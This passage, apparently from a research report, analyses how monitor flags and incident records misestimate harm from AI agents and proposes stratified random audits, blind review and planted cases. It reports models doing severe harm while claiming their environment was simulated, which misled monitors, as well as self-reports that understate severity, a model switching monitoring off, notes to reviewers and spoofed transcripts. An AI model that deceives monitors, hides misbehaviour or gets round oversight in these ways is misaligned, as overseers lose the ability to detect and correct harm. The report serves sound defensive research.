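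A model's claim that its environment is simulated may also predict harm. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In 76% of those harmful runs, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but described the people or organisations it met as bots or actors. Two newer models did severe harm only when they wrote that the environment was simulated. If real runs followed the same pattern, such claims would predict harm, but any monitor that believed them would miss it, which is the masked case in the earlier table. Anthropic is cautious about this evidence because the models were right that the environment was simulated.

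Howe and Carroll (2025) produced a similar effect in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to give one kind of answer, such as complying with harmful requests or recommending the riskier of two options. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training continued, the model broke the principles more often and increasingly wrote excuses for doing so. In one case it wrote that a racist essay would help society because the anger it caused would lead to change.

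The monitor was the original model, before training. It judged each answer twice, once with the reasoning and once without. On every task, training increased the number of violations that the monitor caught when it saw only the answer but approved when it also saw the reasoning. This count excludes violations that the monitor caught only with the reasoning, so it doesn't measure the net change in the monitor's sensitivity.

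A larger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made the same mistake in at most 2 of 60 cases. Howe and Carroll still expect problems because developers usually choose small monitors to save time and money. But even a more capable monitor may not be enough. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than Flash-Lite, was the first stage of Anthropic's offline monitor, and it accepted Mythos 5's account.

Howe and Carroll also point out that a chain of thought can accurately record how a model reached its decision and still mislead a monitor, if the model was reasoning towards a conclusion it already favoured. Evidence that the text is faithful to the model's thinking is therefore not enough to show that a monitor can rely on it.

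The link between reasoning and detection can also change between versions of a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that the company accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought in a fraction of runs. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. A detection ratio measured before such training might not hold afterwards.

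### Reports that models file on themselves

Some developers might hope to avoid monitors' errors by having models report their own misbehaviour. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models a tool for doing so. Each report gave the type and severity of the misbehaviour and went to an AI or human monitor. The tasks were meant to elicit sycophancy, cheating and bias. They included maths and science problems with planted hints, and requests for advice in which the model could see the user's age or other personal details. A separate judge, GPT-5, read each full session and decided whether the model had misbehaved and how severely.

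When reporting was optional, the models filed about 16 reports for every 100 cases that called for one. They filed about 87 when the instructions required them to use the tools at least once, and about 147 when their evaluation depended on using them. The last condition produced more reports than cases of misbehaviour, so even the optional reports may include some about harmless sessions, and the rate of 16 per 100 can't be used as a measure of sensitivity.

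The models' severity ratings were almost useless for identifying serious cases. Of the 478 reported cases that GPT-5 rated medium or high, the models rated 474 low and none high. Golchin and Wetter write that models never self-report high-severity misbehaviour, but one of their examples is a case that GPT-5 rated high and the model reported as low. Staff who read every report would find such a case, but if they read only the reports that models rated medium or above, they would see at most 4 of the 478.

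Models were better at naming the type of misbehaviour, though not consistently. Two labelled their sycophancy correctly every time and their cheating at least 95% of the time. Another, gpt-oss-120b, labelled only about 32% of its cheating correctly in one version of the experiment and called most of the rest sycophancy. A count of self-reported cheating would therefore have understated how often that model cheated.

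Willingness to report is a hidden property that differs between models. When Golchin and Wetter made the first two calls to a model's chosen tool fail, DeepSeek-V4-Pro turned monitoring off in 47% of runs in one version of the test, while two other models did so in at most 3%. When the human monitors had the titles junior, senior and lead, the models rarely chose a senior monitor and almost never a lead.

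A database of self-reports would make the most candid models look the worst. Suppose two models each misbehave in 100 of 1,000 runs, and one reports 40 of these cases while the other reports 5. The more candid model would appear to misbehave eight times as often. Researchers who compared the two models' internal activity might find a difference related to candour and mistake it for a sign of misbehaviour.

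The 478 cases depend on GPT-5's ratings, and GPT-5 read the same reasoning that can mislead other monitors. The tasks were also artificial. Still, GPT-5's errors could hardly explain why the models chose "low" almost every time.

A model's answers can also depend on who it expects to read them. When Anthropic paused the PyPI transcript and asked Mythos 5 about real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, compared with 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read.

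### Scores that decide which cases get reviewed

Sometimes developers build the property score into the detector deliberately. The probes that Google DeepMind developed for Gemini are one example. Kramár and colleagues describe a *cascade*, in which a cheap probe handles the clear cases and passes the rest to a language model. It uses two thresholds:

- If the probe score is at or below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
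- If the score is between the thresholds, the language model decides.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt.

In one configuration, the language model read only 8% of prompts, and the cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though with wide margins of error. The cascade suits a company that wants protection at low cost, but it makes it harder for a researcher to test later whether the probe score predicts misuse, because the score alone determines the label outside the middle band.

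Suppose reviewers have 1,000,000 transcripts, the harmful rate is 0.1% at every score, and they read only the tenth with the highest scores. They label all 100,000 correctly and find 100 incidents, while the other 900 harmful transcripts go unread. The recorded rate is 0.1% in the top tenth and zero below it, so the recorded risk ratio is infinite, as it would be if the scores had been drawn at random.

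Kramár and colleagues avoid this circularity by testing on separate collections of known attacks and harmless prompts. It would arise if someone treated the live system's flags as evidence of which prompts were harmful, then used them to evaluate the probe or train its successor.

Detection can depend on a property even when the detector doesn't measure it. Suppose the company uses a misuse probe to select the top tenth of transcripts for review, and a researcher is studying doubt with a different probe. Doubt is present in 100,000 of the transcripts, and 30% of these fall in the top tenth of misuse scores, compared with 7.8% of the rest. Two probes that read the same activations could easily overlap this much. If neither score is related to harm, reviewers will record 30 incidents among the transcripts with doubt and 70 among the other 900,000, so doubt will appear to raise the risk almost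 fourfold.

A property can also affect detection by changing the length of transcripts. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts often fail on long ones. This can happen when a probe averages its score over all tokens. If 50 suspicious tokens score 4 each and every other token scores −1, the average is 1.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but about −1 in a prompt of 10,000. With such a probe, any property that makes transcripts longer could lower detection. One of Kramár and colleagues' new designs uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, so harmless text can't dilute them.

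When a high score stops a run, it can also prevent the harm. In all three incident transcripts, each of the cyber classifiers that Anthropic tested flagged more than 40% of turns, including many from before the model reached the public internet. Because a single flag is enough to end a session, the models could not have gone on to attack anyone if these classifiers had been active. High scores would then appear to predict less harm if researchers counted completed attacks and more harm if they counted blocked sessions, although nobody would know how many of the blocked sessions would have led to harm.

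### Probes trained on a judge's labels

A probe can come to imitate a monitor even if it plays no part in detection. Developers need labelled examples to train it, and the cheapest source is a language-model judge or the existing incident records. A probe that learns those labels well estimates the chance that a case gets recorded. For a transcript with activations x, this is

s(x) × h(x) + f(x) × (1 − h(x))

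the same formula as before, except that harm, sensitivity and the false-flag rate can now vary with the activations. If harm is equally likely for every x, the probe can learn only the differences in s and f. The result is a model of the monitor's habits, and held-out labels from the same monitor will appear to confirm that it works.

Genuine incidents are also scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to recognise spam and dishonest answers from as few as one to ten positive examples. Adding many negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) worked better on average than using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. For the five best kinds of probe, the extra negatives raised the AUC by about 0.05 on both tasks. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain almost disappeared.

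Their negative examples came from labelled datasets. A developer working from incident records would probably use unflagged transcripts, and some of these are harmful. In the running example, assuming no false flags, the records contain 195 harmful transcripts and miss 805. The missed ones make up less than 0.1% of the negative examples, but they outnumber the positive examples by about four to one. They also contain the kinds of harm that the monitor tends to miss, so a probe trained with them as negative examples would learn to miss those harms too.

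Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra positive examples. Doubling the number of examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Expanding the set ten or twenty times made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples. They suggest that the probes were starting to learn the style of the generated text. This is indirect evidence that a probe can learn how its examples were produced instead of what they have in common. However, the result concerns generated text rather than a judge's labels, and spam is a much simpler concept than misaligned behaviour.

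Fine-tuning a language model as a monitor can create a similar problem. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to detect safety violations in code. Its miss rate fell from 59% to zero on that kind of violation, but rose to 86% on coding tasks where a model had exploited loopholes in the test. A developer who tested the monitor only on the kind of violation it was trained on would have found no misses.

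A judge may also leave the worst cases unlabelled. Howe and Carroll first tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, but both refused to grade most of the responses to harmful requests, even after being told the work was safety research. Dropping ungraded responses from a training set would remove many of the examples that the probe most needs to recognise.

Better labels are hard to get when the property or the harm involves intent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as *strategic deception*, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model's false statement can resemble an opossum playing dead, which is instinctive, or a poker player's bluff, which is chosen because of what an opponent will believe.

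In one example, a model was trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. The summaries alone don't show whether the model planned to conceal its bias or only acquired a habit of describing some people more harshly.

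Another difficulty is that researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional situation that calls for deception, and the model may simply be role-playing as instructed. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with MASK, a set of honesty tests that Tyagi and Heimersheim used to train their dishonesty probes. If many of the "dishonest" answers in MASK are role-play, a probe that identifies them accurately may still miss a model that is deceiving its user on its own initiative. A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe, so an answer that contradicts its earlier statements may be honest.

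Labels taken from the chain of thought avoid some of these problems. Smith and colleagues consider them sound for current models but doubt that they will always be enough. In a study of detection, these labels also bring back the earlier problem, because the reasoning that supplies the label may also affect the monitor.

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by defining the harmful behaviour as an act. A reviewer can tell whether a model published a malicious package without deciding whether it meant to deceive anyone. That doesn't help if the property itself is an intention, because a probe for deceptive intent still needs reliable examples of intent.

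### What people notice

Human reporters can only report harm they notice, and a deleted account is easier to notice than a copied one. A property that made a model clumsy could therefore raise the number of complaints without raising the amount of harm. People may also notice the damage without realising that an AI system caused it. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, but Anthropic found the incident by searching its own transcripts.

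People who review flags can also make mistakes. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some of its automated monitors' flags on training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and every flag needed a human decision. During a freeze that began in April, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix.

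These were decisions about training environments, and Anthropic does not report how often reviewers made this mistake or which flags they tended to dismiss. The case shows that human review can lower sensitivity. It doesn't show that any property of a model affected the reviewers, though this could happen. In February the company found that Mythos Preview, another of its models, had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments, even in tasks that had never mentioned one. It discarded three days of training to remove this and related habits. A reviewer who read such notes might judge the model more leniently.

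Reviewers might also see the probe score before they decide. Suppose they would confirm half of all ambiguous flags without seeing the score, but confirm 60% when it is high and 40% when it is low. They would then confirm high-scoring ambiguous flags 1.5 times as often as low-scoring ones, even if the cases were otherwise identical. Hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a decision would prevent this, and the same precaution applies to a language-model judge.

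Whether limited review causes bias depends on how the transcripts are chosen. Before the July incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. Choosing such a sample at random would leave the detection ratio unchanged, but choosing transcripts that looked odd to staff would change it if the property made transcripts look odd.

### Checking for dependence

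If researchers suspect that a particular cue affects a monitor, they can remove the cue from a transcript and run the monitor again. Anthropic did this by deleting all of Mythos 5's reasoning. Deleting only the claims of simulation would be more precise, as would adding such claims to harmful transcripts that lack them. In both cases, researchers should count changes in both directions. Imagine 60 harmful transcripts that contain the cue:

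| | Flagged without the cue | Missed without the cue |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged with the cue | 40 | 2 |
| Missed with the cue | 12 | 6 |

The cue hides 12 cases that would otherwise be detected and exposes 2 that would otherwise be missed, so sensitivity falls from 87% (52 of 60) without the cue to 70% (42 of 60) with it. Counting only the 12 hidden cases, as Howe and Carroll did in their experiment, would overstate the loss.

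The test should also include harmless transcripts, because removing the reasoning may remove the innocent explanation for an odd-looking action and so raise the false-flag rate. Anthropic gives no flag rate for ordinary transcripts without reasoning, so the rise to 50% on the Mythos 5 transcript doesn't show that the monitor would work better overall with the reasoning removed.

A second check compares the monitor's miss rates at different levels of the property. It needs harmful cases that researchers found or created without the monitor's help, because a collection of the monitor's own flags contains no misses. Suppose researchers have 40 such cases with high scores on the property and 40 with low scores, and the monitor catches 30 and 20 of them. It is then 1.5 times as likely to catch a high-scoring case, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.05 to 2.15. If the recorded risk ratio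 were 2 and there were no false flags, dividing 2 by each end of that interval would put the true risk ratio between about 0.9 and 1.9. That range includes 1, so 80 known cases would leave it unclear whether the property predicted harm. Allowing for chance variation in the recorded ratio would widen the range further.

Because known harmful transcripts are scarce and harmless ones are easy to find, researchers can also test whether the score predicts flags among transcripts that careful review has shown to be harmless. Every flag in this group is false, so any association between score and flags must come from false flags. If the monitor flags 30 of 1,000 high-scoring harmless transcripts and 90 of 9,000 low-scoring ones, the false-flag rates are 3% and 1%. This difference would show that the monitor responds to the property or to something that accompanies it.

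Equal rates in this last test would be less informative, especially if the monitor hardly ever flags harmless transcripts. A claim of simulation could stop such a monitor from flagging real attacks yet barely change its flag rate on harmless transcripts, because it would flag almost none of them anyway.

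## Designing audits that do not rely on flags

To estimate the harm that incident records miss, researchers have to read some transcripts that nobody flagged. They need an *audit sample*, a set of cases chosen for careful review in which each case had a known probability of being chosen. This lets them generalise from the transcripts they read to the rest.

### A two-stage audit

The first stage covers every transcript but collects only cheap information: the property score and whether a monitor flagged the transcript. In the second stage, people carefully review a small random sample. The procedure has five steps:

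1. Define the population, for example every agent run in one quarter, and list all of its transcripts, including any that no monitor read.
2. Divide the list by property level and by whether a monitor flagged the transcript. Two levels of the property give four groups, which statisticians call *strata*.
3. Draw transcripts at random within each stratum and write down the probability of selection. It can differ between strata but can't be zero in any of them.
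4. Have reviewers label each transcript without knowing its score or whether a monitor flagged it.
5. Weight each labelled transcript by the inverse of its probability of selection, so that one with a 1-in-90 chance counts as 90.

A stratified audit can work even if the property score is inaccurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) stratified language models' answers by the models' stated confidence. The models were often badly overconfident, but partial audits still recovered their true accuracy, because the method relies only on random selection within each stratum and known stratum sizes. An uninformative probe would therefore make an audit less efficient without biasing it.

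In the running example without false flags, the monitors flagged 60 harmful transcripts with the property and 135 without it. Suppose reviewers read all 195, plus 10,000 unflagged transcripts from each group, and make no mistakes. They can expect to find about 4 missed cases in the sample with the property and 8 or 9 in the sample without it. The table shows a random sample in which they find 4 and 8.

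| Stratum | Transcripts | Truly harmful | Reviewed | Weight | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| With the property, flagged | 60 | 60 | 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| With the property, unflagged | 99,940 | 40 | 10,000 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Without it, flagged | 135 | 135 | 135 | 1 | 135 | 135 |
| Without it, unflagged | 899,865 | 765 | 10,000 | 90 | 8 | 720 |

The estimated harm rates are 0.100% with the property (100 in 100,000) and 0.095% without it (855 in 900,000). The estimated risk ratio is 1.05, compared with 4 in the records. If the last row had 9 finds, the ratio would be 0.95.

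Leaving out the weights would wrongly make the property look protective. Reviewers read 10,060 transcripts with the property and found 64 harmful, and read 10,135 without it and found 143 harmful. Dividing these rates directly gives a ratio of 0.45.

### What a handful of finds can show

An estimate based on 4 finds is very uncertain. At 95% confidence, 4 finds are compatible with an expected number from 1.1 to 10.2, which becomes 11 to 102 missed cases when multiplied by the weight of 10. The 8 finds without the property are compatible with about 310 to 1,420 missed cases. Combining the two intervals puts the risk ratio between about 0.5 and 2.4. This audit of 20,000 unflagged transcripts would rule out the ratio of 4 in the records, but it would leave open whether the property doubled the rate of harm or nearly halved it.

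When harm is rare, the standard error relative to the estimate depends mostly on how many harmful cases reviewers find. It is about 50% of the estimate with 4 cases and about 10% with 100. Finding 100 cases in the group without the property would take about 118,000 reviews. The group with the property contains only 40 missed cases, so reviewers could not find 100 there even if they read all 99,940 unflagged transcripts.

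Audits of rare harm will often find nothing. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random transcripts are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. If an audit finds no harm in n transcripts, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. With 3,000 transcripts, the limit is 0.1%, as high as the rate of all harm in the running example. Among the 899,865 unflagged transcripts without the property, a rate of 0.1% would mean 900 missed cases. The actual number is 765, and a random sample of 3,000 transcripts from that group would have an 8% chance of containing none of them. A sample of the same size from the group with the property would have a 30% chance of containing no missed cases.

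The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful transcript they read. If they recognise half, the upper limit doubles to 0.2%. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised more detail. Readers can't calculate an upper limit from such a report without knowing how many transcripts the scan covered, how METR chose them and what share of real attacks the scan would have caught.

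### Where to spend the reviews

The best way to divide a fixed number of reviews depends on what the auditors want to estimate. To estimate the total amount of harm, they should sample each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. In the running example, about 18,600 of the 20,000 reviews would go to the unflagged group without the property and 1,400 to the unflagged group with it. Reviewers would then expect to find less than one missed case with the property, which is too few to estimate a risk ratio. For the ratio, the best division is about 8,100 reviews with the property and 11,900 without it, and an equal split is almost as good.

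Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, with 200 human labels. Because they wanted an overall rate, splitting the labels equally among confidence levels worked poorly. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points with an equal split, and 2.5 points when each level's share of the labels matched its share of the answers.

Auditors can also read more of the transcripts that look suspicious, as long as they keep sampling the rest. Suppose a second monitor gives every unflagged transcript a suspicion score, and in the group without the property, the top tenth of scores contains 60% of the missed harm. The best use of 10,000 reviews is then to read 2,900 transcripts from the top tenth and 7,100 from the rest. Reviewers would expect to find 17 or 18 harmful transcripts, compared with 8 or 9 in a simple random sample of the same size.

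The estimate improves less than one would expect from the number of finds. Its standard error falls from about 262 missed cases to 222, the same gain as 40% more reviews would give. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring transcripts, where reviewers expect fewer than three finds, each representing 114 cases. Auditors who read only the highest-scoring tenth would learn nothing about the 306 missed cases outside it.

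#### Stopping early

Auditors may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow this, because it is valid only if the sample size was fixed beforehand. If auditors keep checking and stop when the result looks convincing, they will be wrong more than 5% of the time. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each review, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so auditors can stop after any review.

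Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, built such a method to check 33,403 species labels from a Kenyan wildlife project. Before each check, the method gives every stratum a probability, draws one stratum and picks a random record from it. An inverse-probability weight turns the expert's verdict into an unbiased estimate of the overall score. For each candidate value of that score, the method runs a bet that nobody could expect to profit from if the value were correct. For a 95% confidence sequence, the method drops a candidate when the winnings against it reach 40 times the starting stake, and the remaining candidates form the interval.

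The method mostly favours large, uncertain strata, but it reserves a share of the checks to allocate in proportion to stratum size. Without this reserve, a stratum where the model predicted no errors would get no checks, so nobody would discover if the prediction was wrong. An audit for missed harm needs the same safeguard, because the unflagged strata are those where the monitor predicted no harm.

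Lin and colleagues needed a median of 603 checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an existing method of the same kind. If the rate of harm were 0.1%, a 2-point margin would be 20 times that rate, so auditors would need a much narrower margin and far more checks.

#### Using a pilot

A small pilot can show whether missed cases or false flags distort the results more. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, studied 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements that a language model had labelled as remote or not, to measure the pay premium for remote jobs. The mislabelled variable in his study is the *treatment*, whose effect he wants to measure, but in a study of whether a hidden property predicts harm, the harm label is the outcome, so his formulas for the bias don't apply directly.

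The pattern of errors is familiar, though. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs but wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of the others as remote. It tended to overlook a single mention of remote work in a long advertisement, and long advertisements are for better-paid jobs, so the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than those it caught. This made the labels understate the pay gap by nearly 40%. Correcting the misses removed the whole bias, while correcting the false positives left it in place.

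The model would have scored well on the usual check, in which reviewers read a sample of flagged cases and count how many are right. Farahat instead recommends a pilot in which reviewers read both flagged and unflagged records to find out which kind of error matters more. In the full audit, they still sample both, but read the most records where missed cases are likely to be. The same advice applies to incident records, because there too a few errors can greatly distort a comparison if they depend on the other variable in it.

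The running example needs a much larger pilot than Farahat's advertisements would. Roughly one in 13 of Farahat's unflagged advertisements was a missed remote job, so reading 100 would turn up about eight. In the running example, one in 2,500 of the unflagged transcripts with the property contains missed harm, compared with one in 1,200 of those without it. A pilot of 500 transcripts from each group would more likely than not find no missed harm.

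#### Letting a model do the reading

Another way to save human effort is to have a language model review a large sample and use human labels only to measure its errors. Choi and colleagues worked out when this needs fewer human labels than a direct audit. On MMLU-Pro, it needed fewer for only 6 of 56 model-judge pairs. Using one judge that was right 84% of the time would have required about four times as many human labels as a direct audit, because the judge accepted too many wrong answers.

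False flags are an even bigger problem when harm is rare. If 0.1% of transcripts are harmful and a judge catches 90% of them, then by Choi and colleagues' formula, an audit using a judge with a false-flag rate of 0.1% would require about a quarter more human labels than a direct audit. With a false-flag rate of 0.01%, it would require only about an eighth as many as the direct audit. Both figures leave out the work of finding enough harmful transcripts to test the judge on, which may be most of the work when harm is rare.

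### What reviewers see and what they get wrong

Careful human reviewers still disagree with one another. *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Meta audited a model that judges whether posts on Threads, the company's social network, match what users have asked to see. They sampled 300 request-post pairs from 48,876, oversampling those the model had rated irrelevant or only partly relevant. Each sampled pair that the model had rated irrelevant represented about 25 in the full set, while each it had rated relevant represented about 361. Three people rated each pair without seeing the model's verdict, and all three agreed on only 118 of the 300. Another rater settled 178 of the disagreements, and the researchers excluded the remaining four pairs for lack of evidence.

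Reviewers may agree more often about harm than about relevance, because whether an agent deleted someone's records is less a matter of taste. But even rare mistakes can distort the results. If reviewers wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless transcripts as harmful, 10,000 reviews produce about 10 false positives, more than the 4 or 8 true positives. After weighting, the estimated harm rate in both groups doubles to 0.2%. If the true risk ratio were 2, the estimate would be 1.5. A second reviewer could remove most of these errors by checking only the 33 or so unflagged transcripts that the first reviewer marked as harmful.

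Harm that reviewers overlook is harder to correct because it is hidden among thousands of transcripts marked harmless. Auditors can estimate how much harm reviewers overlook by mixing transcripts known to be harmful into the review queue. This would also show whether reviewers stop paying attention after hundreds of harmless transcripts in a row.

Reviewers shouldn't see the probe score, the monitor's verdict or which stratum a transcript came from. Flagged and unflagged transcripts should be shuffled into one queue, since a batch of only flagged transcripts would reveal the verdict. Farahat similarly hid salaries from the people labelling his job advertisements. When one reader could see the salary, that reader's labels for remote work tracked pay about three times as steeply as when it was hidden, though he calls the difference suggestive rather than conclusive.

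Hiding the score from reviewers doesn't hide the property if the property shows in the text. A reviewer who reads Mythos 5's repeated claims that its environment was simulated may be persuaded by them, as Anthropic's offline monitor was. Removing the reasoning from the text would also remove evidence. Farahat found a similar problem in job advertisements, where deleting every sentence that mentioned pay also deleted the mention of remote work in 6% to 12% of advertisements. The monitor for Anthropic's research model flagged nothing without the reasoning, and Anthropic suggests that in this case it may be hard to tell from the transcript alone that any harm occurred.

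One solution is to have reviewers judge each transcript twice. They record one verdict after seeing only the instructions, actions and results, and a second after also reading the reasoning. If the two verdicts differ more for transcripts with the property, the reasoning is affecting reviewers as well as monitors.

Reviewers also need facts from outside the transcript, such as whether the network was open and who owned the systems the model reached. They should check existing records before relying on them for these facts. In 86% of the cases in Farahat's data where the model seemed to have wrongly labelled an advertisement as remote, the advertisement's text described the job as remote and the employer's entry in the database was wrong.

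### Transcripts that never enter the sample

An audit of logs can't measure harm in runs that weren't logged. Suppose that 2% of an agent's runs are unlogged and that a perfect audit of the rest finds a harm rate of 0.1%. Choi and colleagues give a formula for the widest range that partial labels allow, from the rate if none of the unseen cases are positive to the rate if all of them are. Here the overall harm rate could be anywhere from 0.098% to 2.1%. The upper end is implausible, but ruling it out requires outside evidence about the unlogged runs rather than more reviews of logged ones.

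The comparison is also less reliable if the property affects logging. Runs that crash or time out might leave incomplete logs, and a property that makes runs longer would make crashes and timeouts more likely.

Logs can also be false. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and METR investigated. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Random sampling doesn't correct for falsified transcripts, so an estimate based on them can be precise but wrong. Auditors can check for falsification by comparing a subset of transcripts with records the agent couldn't alter, such as network logs kept on a separate machine.

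### Planted cases

Because missed harm is rare, reviewers spend nearly all of an audit reading harmless transcripts. Developers can avoid this by planting transcripts with known harmful actions in the monitoring system and counting how many it catches, which measures sensitivity directly.

Suppose developers plant 200 harmful transcripts with the property and 200 without it, and the monitors catch 120 of the first group and 30 of the second. The estimated detection ratio is 4, with a 95% interval from about 2.8 to 5.7. Dividing the recorded risk ratio of 4 by each end of this interval puts the true risk ratio between 0.7 and 1.4. This range is narrower than the one from the random audit, and it required 400 transcripts instead of 20,000.

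The result is reliable only to the extent that planted harm resembles real harm. If the planted attacks were more blatant than real ones, the monitors might catch 90% of those with the property and 60% of those without it. The detection ratio would appear to be 1.5, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the property raised the risk of harm 2.7-fold.

The planted cases must resemble real ones at each level of the property, which is hard to arrange. Auditors can isolate how claims that a run is simulated affect the monitor by adding them to a harmful transcript or deleting them. But real runs with such claims may differ in other ways, such as being longer or containing subtler attacks. If a probe measures the property, a model that reads a planted transcript may have different activations from one that chose the same actions itself.

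Developers could instead collect harmful runs from simulated environments, but the sample would tend to include too many runs in which the model had recognised the simulation. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its own replications, where messages supposedly from people were written by a language model and can read that way.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines how companies report tests of their offline monitoring. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about this monitoring. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how often those attacks pass later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice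 only obvious misbehaviour.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment, the share of planted attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also asks them to make planted attacks similar to the real ones they worry about. The separate shares matter because losses compound across stages. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks, a filter passes on 60% of those and reviewers escalate 80% of what they see, the whole system catches 43% of attacks.

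None of the five recommendations includes reporting results by property level. A company that followed them all would show how much harm it misses, but outsiders still couldn't calculate a detection ratio for any particular property. A small random audit would complement the planted cases. Developers can compare the few real missed cases it finds with the planted ones to see whether the planted ones were too easy to detect.

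### Anthropic's transcript scans

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models shows how much a large search can find without a random sample. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first round, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, the review had identified three incidents in six runs. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published, so waiting for complaints might have turned up none of the incidents.

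This search missed runs that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's account suggests that these runs were never on the list of 141,006. If so, the audit went wrong at its first step, defining the population, and even a careful reading of the whole list would not have found the incident.

The second round started from a much wider population of about 481 million transcripts. The screen passed 9.2 million of them to Claude, whose review found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. This is good evidence that break-ins with visible signs of internet access were very rare in the transcripts Claude reviewed, but much weaker evidence about the other 472 million.

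Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that a search is sensitive. Even if the four were a random sample of all incidents, a search that caught only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. The sample was not random, because all four came from evaluations built by the same partner. Anthropic had also found three of them by looking for runs with internet access, so a screen for signs of internet access was likely to find those three again.

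A random sample of the screened-out transcripts would test the screen, but Anthropic doesn't report drawing one. Such a sample couldn't rule out further incidents. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean transcripts would still allow up to about 472,000 harmful ones among the 472 million. Reviewers would need to read about 14 million transcripts to lower that limit to 100, more than there were in the whole second stage.

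The sample would be more useful for checking the screen's assumption that transcripts without visible signs had no internet access. Undetected access is probably more common than undetected break-ins, so a smaller sample could reveal it. If staff checked network records for 10,000 screened-out runs and found that 10 had been online, that would imply that about 472,000 of all screened-out runs had been online, and Anthropic would know that the screen had a serious gap. Staff could learn more from the same number of checks by sampling cybersecurity evaluations more heavily than the rest.

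An outside group could also draw the sample. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents and has access to transcripts from outside the period when they happened. Its November 5 report on Anthropic was a separate study of how the company uses AI in its research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Anthropic did use a weighted sample to answer the related question of how often its models, during training, did something reckless, dishonest or risky and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. Staff sampled training episodes from groups of related tasks, had a language model grade them, and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each group. On certain computer and website tasks, the estimated rate was about 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training and 0.14% late in training. For the later Mythos 5.1, it was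 0.022%.

Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates such as these, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient distorts comparisons less. That holds only if the grader makes the same errors in every condition. The figures also can't show whether believing the environment is simulated predicts bad behaviour, because an episode counted only if it contained both the act and that justification. Testing the link would also require measuring how often models did the same things without the justification, and how often they called the environment simulated and behaved well.

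## Estimating base rates without enforcement records

A random audit of transcripts takes a lot of reading, so companies and researchers often rely on numbers that already exist, such as how many transcripts a monitor flagged, how many accounts a company banned or how many incidents a database lists, but none of these is a rate of harm. The number of bans depends on how much people use the system, what share of that use the company monitors, how well the monitors work and how strict the rules are. Suppose a company bans 500 accounts in one quarter and 1,000 in the next. If usage grew by 25% and the company extended its monitoring from half of all traffic to 80%, bans would double even if the rate of misuse stayed the same. A user who broke the rules once also adds one ban to the total, the same as a user who broke them 200 times.

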